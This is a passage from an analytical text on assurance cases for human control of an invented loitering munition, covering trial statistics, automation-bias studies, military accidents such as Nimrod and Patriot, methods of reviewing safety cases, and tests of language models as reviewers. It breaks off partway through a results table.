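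Simulation covers more of the system. Engineers can vary the wind, the haze and the starting height, and even at real speed 2,995 dives of 12 seconds each take only about 10 hours. But the results describe the simulated munition, which may differ from the real one. If the simulated radio link ignores ridges, a million successful runs won't show what happens in a valley. Engineers can check the simulation by recording its prediction before each live trial and comparing it with what happens. Simulation also helps them choose live trials, because they can search thousands of combinations of conditions for the few that leave the munition almost no time to turn away.

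### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose that the stop function fails with probability *p* each time somebody needs it. The chance that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5 percent, it will work 10 times in a row about 60 percent of the time, so 10 successes show very little. It will work 59 times in a row slightly less than 5 percent of the time. Testers who see 59 successes and no failures can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure probability is below 5 percent. For a confidence level *C*, the number of trials is

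n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. At 95 percent confidence:

| Failure probability is below | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 |

The 95 percent is how often the test would catch a bad system. The chance that this particular munition is good can be higher or lower, because it also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

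The radio trial in the argument tree had 400 commands. If all of them arrived in time, they support a failure probability below about 0.75 percent, at least in conditions like those of the trial. The 30 interrupted dives support only a failure probability below about 9.5 percent, even if the munition turned away in time on every one. An author who wants to claim that it turns away in 99 of 100 dives needs 299 successful dives, or a good argument that fewer are enough.

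Insisting on no failures at all also rejects many good systems. A stop function that fails in only 1 of 100 attacks would get through 59 trials without a failure only 55 percent of the time. Testers can allow some failures if they run more trials:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to support a figure below 5 percent | Chance of passing if the true figure is 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55 percent |
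| 1 | 93 | 76 percent |
| 4 | 181 | 96 percent |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan 59 trials, see one failure and then continue to 93, they have given the munition two chances to pass, and their confidence is about 92.5 percent instead of 95. A programme under pressure to deliver might extend the trial several times. The assurance case should therefore include the plan the testers wrote beforehand and every trial they ran.

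### When the trial doesn't match the war

The formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure and that one result doesn't affect the next. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA engineers, use the same model in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and warn that the analysis gets harder if the failure probability changes over time. It will change when people are part of the system, because an operator performs differently in the sixth hour of a shift than in the first.

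When 10 operators judge 300 attacks, the results provide less evidence than 300 separate trials would, because an operator who has misunderstood one kind of picture will misjudge it repeatedly. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 to 1. With 30 attacks each and a modest *r* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9. The 300 attacks are then equivalent to about 77 separate trials, which is enough to support a claim that the failure probability is below 5 percent but far too few to support a claim that it is below 1 percent. Recruiting more operators would help more than giving the same 10 people more attacks to judge.

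The trials also have to resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in operation, and that nobody knows how to calculate software's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Representative trials can be very expensive. If operators in service have a reason to stop one attack in 200, they would have to go through about 11,800 attacks in trials to meet 59 such cases. Testers will probably have to present reasons to stop, such as an ambulance, more often than operators would see them in service, and then find other evidence of how boredom affects operators.

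Military testers have often made trials too predictable. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship with the highly automated Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Three weeks later the General Accounting Office, which audited the US government for Congress, published a report on Aegis testing, based on interviews from before the accident. According to *Machine Failing*, Ding's (2024) study of software in military accidents, the report found that crews could roughly predict the direction, timing and type of test threats. One clue was that other aircraft left the area shortly before a test began. The tested version of Aegis also differed from the one on ships.

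A trial can also be too short. In 1991 a Patriot air defence system failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in its software grew worse the longer the computer ran, so the system would probably have passed any number of short tests. Technical specialists had written a correction, but nobody hurried to install it because they doubted that operators would run the computer long enough for the error to matter without restarting it.

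When a trial reveals a fault, the engineers will correct it, and the correction may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the correction except to run the software for a long time again. So successful trials from before the correction can't simply be added to those after it.

### Failures too rare to find

Demonstrating a very small failure probability takes an impractical number of trials. Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a 10-hour mission. Testers running 10 copies continuously would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Stopping at the first failure also makes this the shortest possible test, and it is statistically poor.

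Fixing faults one by one doesn't solve this problem, because developers find and remove the most frequent faults early. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini mention, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also calculated that an observer who starts with no opinion about the software, and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should expect an even chance that it will run for another 1,000. A claim that it will run for a million hours without failing therefore has to rest almost entirely on what the observer believed before the test.

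A manufacturer might justify this earlier belief by pointing to its previous good products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we knew nothing about it before, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight good weapons in a row give 9/10, which is encouraging but still leaves a one in ten chance of failure, far above one in a billion. The formula also assumes that the ninth weapon is like the other eight. Combining a good record with a long test helps, but not dramatically.

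Engineers still face this limit thirty years later. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the industrial standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its top integrity level, while recognising that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that tests can put an upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but in practice the bound is not low enough for aircraft.

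The munition's main control requirement is less demanding. A few hundred test attacks could show whether operators stop 95 in 100, and the hard part is making those attacks realistic. The limit does apply to claims such as "the munition will never attack outside its search area". A few hundred successful flights are several orders of magnitude too few to support such a claim. A programme would do better to rely on a simple, separate safeguard and a proof of its logic, and to admit how much the claim depends on them.

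### The stop function as a chain

To estimate how often the whole stop function works, an engineer can multiply the success rates of its parts. Suppose that an attack has a listed reason to stop. The radio link carries the picture and the command in time in 98 of every 100 such attacks, the operator makes the correct decision in time in 95, and the mechanism that turns the munition away works in 99.9. These figures are invented, like the others. If the three links fail independently:

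0.98 × 0.95 × 0.999 ≈ 0.93

The operator stops about 93 of every 100 attacks that should be stopped, so the munition misses its pass mark of 95 even though each link reaches 95 by itself. A perfect mechanism would add only a tenth of a percentage point. To reach 95, operators would have to decide correctly in just over 97 of 100 attacks. The money should therefore go to the display, the training or a longer warning before the dive, although the mechanism is much easier to test.

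The munition also breaks off a dive when it loses the link. If it detects every link failure, the total becomes 0.999 × (0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02) ≈ 0.95, and the munition passes. But the operator stops no more attacks than before. The case should give both figures, 95% for the protection of people near the radar and 93% for the operator's control.

The multiplication assumed that a problem with the link makes a mistake by the operator no more likely. In war the two tend to arrive together. An air-defence unit under attack switches on several radars and jams the radio, so the reports come all at once and the picture freezes while the operator is trying to read it. Suppose that 80 of every 100 attacks are quiet and 20 are contested in this way:

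| Attacks | Link | Operator | Mechanism | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| Contested | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| All | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.93 |

The bottom row has the same averages as before and almost the same total, so an engineer who looked only at the total would not notice that operators stop just 71 in 100 contested attacks. The total is very slightly better than multiplying the averages would give, because two failures in the same attack affect only one attack. The enemy has a lot of influence over how many attacks are contested, and if all of them are, the figure for the whole operation is 71. A trial report that gives one average for all conditions is therefore of little use to a commander who expects jamming.

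A backup helps much less if it tends to fail at the same time as what it backs up. Suppose the armed force adds a second operator who can also stop the attack, and each operator misses 5 in 100 attacks that should be stopped. If the misses were independent, both operators would miss only 0.25 in 100. But they are looking at the same picture, and if 3 of each operator's 5 misses come from pictures that nobody could read, both will miss at least 3 in 100, which is 12 times as many.

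Butler and Finelli describe a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini offer the explanation that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail too. The same is surely true of hazy pictures, where one misreading makes another more likely.

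Testing can't show that rare failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, they would coincide about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually coincided once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, testers could run the programs for 100 years and most likely never see it happen. For the munition, it is better to give the second person a different source of information, such as a picture from another aircraft, than to claim that two people at identical screens are independent.

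### Experiments with operators

The operator's 0.95 is the number in the chain that most needs to be tested by experiment. Researchers have studied automation bias, or too much trust in a machine, since the 1990s, and some of their results are much worse than 0.95.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Half of them had a computer aid that was usually right but sometimes failed to point out an event. On those events, students with the aid responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for students who had to watch the instruments themselves. If the munition's operators did as badly as the students with the aid, the chain would stop about 58 percent of the attacks it should (0.98 × 0.59 × 0.999 ≈ 0.58). Trained operators would presumably do better, but the armed force needs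 to find out by how much.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent experiment, closer to the use of a weapon, in which 558 people played the operator of an armed drone. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of them again without its mark and decided from memory whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion, and participants could change their decision. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

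The task was deliberately hard, the participants were not soldiers and no lives were at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to military use. But the participants made their own decision before hearing from the robot, whereas the munition's operator sees the software's choice before forming a judgment and has only a few seconds to disagree.

Training may not be a simple way to prevent over-reliance on AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were somewhat wary of it, those who knew a little relied on it too readily, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. An armed force could read this as a warning about very short courses, but the survey tested members of the public, not course graduates.

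None of this gives a figure for a particular weapon. The munition's designers would have to run their own experiment. Ordinary operators would judge attacks with and without the software's recommendation, and some recommendations would be deliberately wrong. The designers would need about 140 attacks in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 95 to 85 correct decisions in 100, and several times as many if each operator judges 30. They should also count the sound attacks that operators stop, as in the pass mark.

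People can also make mistakes when the machine gives them accurate data, as happened on the Vincennes. Aegis data correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, yet the crew reported that it was descending, as a hostile aircraft might. The display didn't show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so crew members had to compare altitude figures taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator of altitude change. Ding doubts that even a very experienced crew would have coped well. A trial of the munition should therefore record what operators believed about each picture as well as which button they pressed.

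### The Patriot in 2003

Records from combat have a great advantage over trials because the enemy is real, but they are usually few and incomplete. An armed force may never learn whether it destroyed the right target, and a mistaken attack that misses may leave no trace.

Patriot systems had only 12 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but they took part in three friendly-fire incidents. On 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired first and destroyed the Patriot battery without killing anyone. About a week after that, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

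Twelve engagements are too few to measure the error rate precisely, since 3 incidents in 12 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 57 percent. But they are enough to reject an optimistic claim. If the true rate had been 1 in 100, three or more incidents in 12 engagements would happen in about one in 5,000 such wars. A few failures can be enough to reject a claim of control that needed hundreds of successes to support it, so an armed force shouldn't wait for a large sample before acting on them.

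People were involved throughout the sequence. The British inquiry found that the crew had "about one minute to decide whether to engage" the Tornado, ten times the 6 seconds that the munition's time budget gives its operator. But the crew lacked good information. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, concluded in 2005 that the system for telling friend from foe had performed poorly and that exercises had already revealed this. The panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Testers had also found that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars. The army neither corrected this nor included it in the operators' training.

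The panel recommended giving operators more control. Ding accepts that the crews were inexperienced and relied too heavily on the automation, but doubts that better operators would have made much difference, because they would still have had little time and little information to overrule the computer. On the evidence he gives, that seems right, because a veto helps very little when operators depend on the faulty system for any reason to use it.

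Ding mostly blames how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors write it to a fixed specification, and operators first try it near the end, when changing the basic design is too expensive. He cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that mattered for safety were made in the earliest design stage. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, said of one early control panel that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings," but the army still fielded it.

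The theory also fits the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker, which killed 10 sailors. Crew members had regularly disabled the touch screen on the ship's new steering system to avoid moving the rudder by accident. A list of such workarounds would have been better evidence about the system than any count of voyages without a collision. The munition's supervisors could easily keep a similar list.

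The study is weaker evidence that early work with operators prevents accidents. Ding chose three cases, all American, because they ended badly. His one example of success is the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, whose developers worked closely with its users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. But a late flight is much easier to recover from than a mistaken missile launch. Still, following the practical advice costs little, and an armed force that tests the munition's display with ordinary operators before finalizing its design can afford to act on the results.

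*The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article in Military Times, describes a similar case in medicine. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, relied on an operator to confirm the machine's actions. Its software had several dangerous faults, and it often halted with poorly explained errors. The machine gave six patients overdoses, three of them fatal.

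### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the US had hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A criminal court would apply a higher standard of proof. The mission also found that US forces had acted recklessly, as Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports.

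*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the head of US Central Command accepted in May that the Pentagon's inquiry linked the strike on the school to an American missile. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) adds that the UN mission rejected the explanation that missiles meant for a neighbouring military site hit the school by accident. If the mission is right, the missiles worked properly and hit the building somebody had chosen.

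How the building was chosen is much less certain. Public accounts rely largely on Bloomberg's reporting, which cites unnamed people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary of that reporting, military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to support targeting decisions, recommended attacking it. Some staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes, and specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site.

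Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) in Outlook India. The Pentagon could settle some of this. Its investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still hadn't published them by late October.

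David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg's account is consistent with this, since it describes Maven as informing a human decision. Maven isn't an autonomous weapon, and nobody has shown that it caused the strike. But if Petraeus and Bloomberg are both right, a person approved the target, and that approval depended on an old record that the software had passed along. The claim "a human approves every target" in an assurance case would still have been true that day. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

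A reviewer would need to know what the person who approved the school saw, how long they spent on it, and how often approvers had rejected Maven's recommendations before. The time alone could indicate how thorough the check was. In a hypothetical case, staff who check 60 sites in four hours have four minutes for each, but only 10 seconds if they check the same list in 10 minutes. A low rejection rate would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the recommendations were good or that nobody was checking them properly.

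An armed force could test whether approvers catch errors in target records by planting some in an exercise. Testers would change the records of some sites, for example by labelling a clinic as a barracks, but leave recent pictures of the clinic where a careful approver would find them. They would then count how many of the altered sites the approvers reject. If the approvers reject all of the first 59, that supports a miss rate below 5 percent under exercise conditions. If they approve most of them, a second approver reading the same records is unlikely to help, and the armed force needs someone with separate information, such as the civilian-harm specialists who reportedly never looked at the school.

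## Reviewing the case and finding its errors

Once the evidence has been collected, someone has to read the whole assurance case and look for mistakes. The British defence ministry had an independent adviser to do this for the safety case of the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, but the adviser signed off the manufacturer's work without reading any of its reports.

### The Nimrod safety case

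On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand, Afghanistan, after refuelling in the air. The fire began in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air pipe. The manufacturer fitted the pipe in about 1969, and the danger grew when the manufacturer's successor added a second hot-air system in about 1979 and again with a permanent refuelling modification in about 1989. Regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002. Work on this safety case ran from 2001 to 2005 and was the best chance anyone had to notice the danger.

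In his executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave calls the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, the manufacturer by then, did the first two phases. It left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and deliberately didn't tell its customer how many. The fire hazard, number H73, was among them. The ministry's project team had put a fairly junior person in charge, didn't read BAE's reports carefully, and then rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said they had graded an explosion in that compartment "improbable" and should have graded it higher. QinetiQ, the defence technology company acting as independent adviser, sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting and asked no intelligent questions there.

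All this rested on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But about 20 of those years came before the refuelling modification, so they are weak evidence that the aircraft was safe as it was in 2006. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a "wake up call".

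The safety case listed the hazard that probably killed the crew as H73 and showed that its assessment was unfinished. Haddon-Cave concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. That is likely, though someone would also have had to pay for the repair. BAE said at first that the cause "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

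Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, described the Nimrod safety case again in a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in it, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. He had also found that consultants made military safety cases long to justify their invoices, and that auditors checked the process and ignored the substance.

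Civilian safety reviews have had similar problems. Haddon-Cave notes that Lord Cullen heard similar criticism of railways, which had a regulator, during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. A former railway inspector told Cullen that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* draws a parallel with a butcher whose errors in handling meat caused an outbreak of illness. The butcher's hazard analysis contained untrue statements and physically impossible claims about how fast meat cooled, and the health officers who inspected the shop missed them.

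### A reviewer's procedure

Yu and colleagues summarise the GSN standard's four-step review. The reviewer identifies the argument, looks for structural errors such as circular arguments and unsupported claims, checks that everything is clear and complete enough to understand, and then asks whether the reasons are convincing. With a very long case, the first step can take so much digging that engineers call it industrial archaeology, and a tired reviewer may end up commenting mainly on the presentation. Reviewers should spend most of their time on the last step, which might go as follows for the invented loitering munition.

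A review should start with the top claim, because if it doesn't match the control requirement, everything below it supports the wrong thing. The requirement is that *operators* stop at least 95 of every 100 attacks that have a listed reason to stop. Suppose the top claim is instead "The munition breaks off at least 95 of every 100 such attacks." On the figures used earlier, that is true only because it counts the dives that the munition abandons when it loses the radio link, while operators stop only 93. A reviewer who compares the two sentences can quickly see the mismatch, but one who began with the radio tests might never notice it.

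The reviewer next checks the inference from each group of smaller claims to the larger one, by assuming that the smaller claims are all true and looking for a way the larger one could still be false. In the munition's argument tree, a current picture is on the screen by second 2, and operators "examine the picture and decide correctly within 6 seconds". The author concludes that they press the button by second 10. But an operator who is checking the munition's battery might not notice the picture until second 5, and would then decide at second 11. Both smaller claims would be true, yet the attack would go ahead. The original time budget counted noticing the picture as part of the 6 seconds, but the author left it out of the claim. An auditor who only checks compliance with a standard would probably miss this gap because, as Adler and Klaes explain, the standard leaves the argument implicit.

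The reviewer then traces the evidence past the summary and the test report to the raw records. SCSC tells authors not to rely on the conclusions of whoever produced the evidence, and reviewers have even more reason not to. The munition's case cites a radio trial in which all 400 stop commands arrived within a second. Suppose the logs contain 412 commands, and the testers excluded 12 late ones as "equipment faults". The exclusions may have been justified, but if they weren't, the failure rate was about 3 percent, four times the limit of 0.75 percent that 400 successes in 400 attempts would have supported.

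No reviewer can trace all the documents behind a large case. The reviewer should trace everything that would invalidate the top claim if it were wrong, and a random sample of the rest. If 1 in 10 of the references is faulty, a sample of 29 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one faulty reference, because 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05.

To find missing defeaters, the reviewer should write their own list before reading the author's, because it is hard to think of new objections after reading twenty old ones. Operators can help a lot with this. One might ask what happens if the shift changes during a dive, or if the commander is on the radio telling the operator to let the attack proceed. If neither is on the author's list, the case has a gap, though it may be easy to fill.

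After that, the reviewer repeats a few tests, choosing the operators and the day at short notice. A small repeat can expose a badly wrong result, but it can't confirm a good one. Operators who stop 95 percent of the attacks they should stop will miss four or more out of 20 less than 2 percent of the time, so four misses would be a strong reason to reopen the original trial. But operators who stop only 85 percent will still miss three or fewer about 65 percent of the time.

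The last job is to write down the findings, the doubts that remain, and what the reviewer didn't examine. For the munition, part of the record might read:

- The top claim counts dives that the munition abandons by itself. The requirement doesn't. The author has to reword the claim and show the operators' figure separately.
- The attention claim leaves out the time it takes to notice a report. The author should measure from the moment the report appears.
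- The testers excluded 12 late commands from the radio trial. Their reasons may be good, but the case doesn't give them.
- Nobody has tested a change of shift during a dive. This doubt remains.
- The reviewer opened 29 of the 400 supporting documents.

QinetiQ would have found the last line awkward. A signature on a case doesn't show whether the signer spent three months on it or an afternoon, and an official deciding about the weapon needs to know that.

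### Thirty-three ways to argue badly

Some errors are so common that a reviewer can look for them by name. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, report how two of them read three published safety cases. Two were about European air traffic, and the third was about storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay. They found 29 fallacies in nine pages of diagrams from the first air traffic case, 14 in two pages of the second, and only two in the waste case. They then combined what they had learned with five general lists of fallacies, and arrived at 33 that matter for safety arguments, in eight groups. Here is one from each, with an invented example:

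| Group | Fallacy | Example from the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | Circular argument | The software needs less checking because operators catch its mistakes, and operators can cope because the software makes so few |
| Diversionary arguments | Irrelevant premise | Forty pages about the radio support a claim that operators recognise ambulances |
| Fallacious appeals | Appeal to common practice | Other armed forces give each operator three munitions, so three must be manageable |
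| Mathematical fallacies | Unrepresentative sample | The manufacturer's test pilots stopped 98 of 100 attacks, so conscripts will too |
| Unsupported assertions | Arguing from ignorance | Nobody has found a way to forge the console's signal, so there isn't one |
| Anecdotal arguments | Correlation implies causation | Wrong attacks became rarer after the new display arrived, so the display works (the unit had also moved to empty country) |
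| Omission of key evidence | Fallacious composition | The picture, the operator and the radio each work, so the stop function works |
| Linguistic fallacies | Equivocation | "In time" means before impact in the trial report and before the last turning point in the claim |

The most frequent problem in the first air traffic case was evidence that didn't bear on the claim it was meant to support. The case gave four reasons for believing that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of them were only that somebody had specified various parts of the programme. *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, by Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez, describes a similar weakness in any argument that rests on having followed a standard's development process, since following the process can't ensure that the evidence is enough for the claim.

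A fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion. The munition's stop function may work even if the author argued for it badly. Some arguments also look fallacious but aren't. "We found no other hazards" is an argument from ignorance if nobody looked, but Greenwell and colleagues accept it if the author describes a thorough search.

The list also omits deliberate deception, on the assumption that safety arguments contain none, and wishful thinking, because authors are unlikely to write it down. After the Nimrod, neither omission looks safe for a weapon. BAE concealed how much work it had left undone, and the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" was wishful thinking that hardly needed to appear on paper. A reviewer who relied only on the list would search the text for bad reasoning, when the worst problem might be a hazard log that nobody had handed over.

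### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who co-ran the experiment with 27 versions of a program, thinks that people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In a passage that SCSC quotes, she says that certifying a system should instead consist of "attempting to show that it is unsafe". Haddon-Cave similarly thought that military safety cases tended to give the answer that the customer or designer wanted.

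The objection applies at least as strongly to control cases. A team that has spent three years on a munition and has a delivery date must write several hundred pages on why people control it. Even an honest team might stop looking once it finds a trial that went well.

One response is to argue from hazards. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York wanted a safety case to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe, and to point out where more work is needed. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" for the same reason. This changes what the people writing a safety case look for, but they can still underrate the hazards they find. The Nimrod's safety case already listed the relevant hazard, and people who believed the aircraft was safe rated that hazard improbable. A munition's team could likewise list "operator doesn't notice the report"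 and rate it improbable.

A stronger version requires the author to include the evidence against each claim. SCSC suggests redefining an assurance case so that it argues for both the "safe" and the "unsafe" characteristics of a system, without bias. SCSC doesn't want to go as far as Leveson, because a case written only to find danger could be biased the other way. It also argues that a case that fails to establish its top claim can still be successful, since people have learned something important from it. Weapons programmes would do well to adopt this view, but a programme manager whose promotion depends on delivery may not agree. Authors can also pad a section on counterevidence as easily as a list of defeaters.

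The reviewers' reward matters more than the format of the review. Reviewers will look harder if they gain from finding faults than if they gain from finishing. An armed force could pay a separate team for each serious fault that the force confirms. Paying for spelling mistakes too would lead the team to report hundreds of them. Deciding who should choose and pay the team is harder when the ministry that would do so also wants the weapon. The armed force could also plant ten errors in a copy of the case, such as a swapped test result or a deleted assumption, and count how many the team finds. If the team finds only four, its report that the rest of the case is sound is very weak evidence. Finding all ten would be encouraging, although planted errors are probably easier to spot than an expert's honest mistakes.

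Leveson's objection still holds in one respect, because the author decides which tests to run and which results to write up, and reviewers mostly see only those results. Reviewers need access to the raw records and to the operators, but even then they can't review a trial that nobody thought to hold. A written case still seems worth having, as a supporter might argue, because it gives reviewers something to criticize, but that is no reason to give credit to a case nobody has reviewed.

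### What studies have found

Nobody has good figures on whether assurance cases prevent accidents, because serious accidents are rare and industries that adopt safety cases usually change other things at the same time, as offshore oil did after Piper Alpha. For a 2017 NASA report, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, then set out the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits. A survey like this can show what experienced people think the method does for them, but not what would have happened to the same projects without it.

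The limited evidence on whether reviewers agree isn't reassuring. In the first air traffic case, one of Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers found 15 fallacies and the other found 18, but only four were the same. This is partly because one bad inference recurred throughout the diagrams and the first reviewer eventually stopped marking it. But if we count that inference only once, the agreement is worse, since about 15 separate problems remain and the reviewers had at most two in common. Each reviewer also complained of ambiguous language in two places, but not the same two.

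The overlap between two reviewers' findings can be used to estimate roughly how many errors both missed. In the other air traffic case, the first reviewer found 10 fallacies and the second found 8, with 4 in common. The second reviewer therefore found 40 percent of the first's fallacies. If that reviewer also found 40 percent of all the fallacies, there were 8 / 0.4 = 20 in total. Together the two found 14, so they missed about six. This estimate assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that every error was equally easy to find. In practice, both reviewers are likely to find the obvious errors, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, so the true number is probably higher.

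The two reviewers, who also wrote the paper, examined only the form of arguments in fields where they had no special expertise. Engineers who knew air traffic control might have agreed more. But an armed force that relies on a single reviewer is assuming that its reviewer is unusually thorough, and it can test that assumption cheaply by hiring a second reviewer who works separately.

Some researchers have tried to avoid the disagreement by calculating how much confidence a case deserves. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined 12 such methods in a 2017 paper. The proposers had usually supported each method with an example that had a plausible-looking answer. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples and got answers that looked implausible. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to field a critical system.

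Two simple rules, invented here for the munition, show how this can happen. Suppose a reviewer gives the picture, attention, radio and turning claims a confidence of 95 percent each. The first rule averages them, so the case scores 95 percent. If the case then loses every trial with operators, and confidence in the attention claim falls to 10 percent, the average is still (95 + 10 + 95 + 95) / 4, or about 74 percent, even though no trial now shows that operators can recognise an ambulance. The second rule multiplies the confidences, which gives 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81 for the original case. If the author then explains the turning claim more carefully by splitting it into five smaller claims, each at 95 percent, the score drops to 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, although the weapon hasn't changed.

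Better rules might avoid both problems. For now, a reviewer could use numbers to decide which claims to check first. An official who gets a single figure for the whole case should ask for the list of doubts instead.

### Language models as reviewers

Review is slow and needs scarce experts, so people have wanted to automate it for some time. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues tried in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2016), before the current language models existed.

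Yu and colleagues tested four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on four published assurance cases. These covered a lane management system for cars, the part of a self-driving system that predicts how other road users will move, a pump that gives patients painkillers, and a messaging server. Each model reviewed each case against the GSN standard's four steps. They tried three kinds of instructions: a plain description of the task, the same with a set of steps to follow, and the same again with an example of a finished review. They ran every combination of model, case, GSN step and instructions five times, for a total of 960 reviews.

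One of the researchers then rated every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The averages over all three were:

| Model | Plain instructions | With steps | With steps and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
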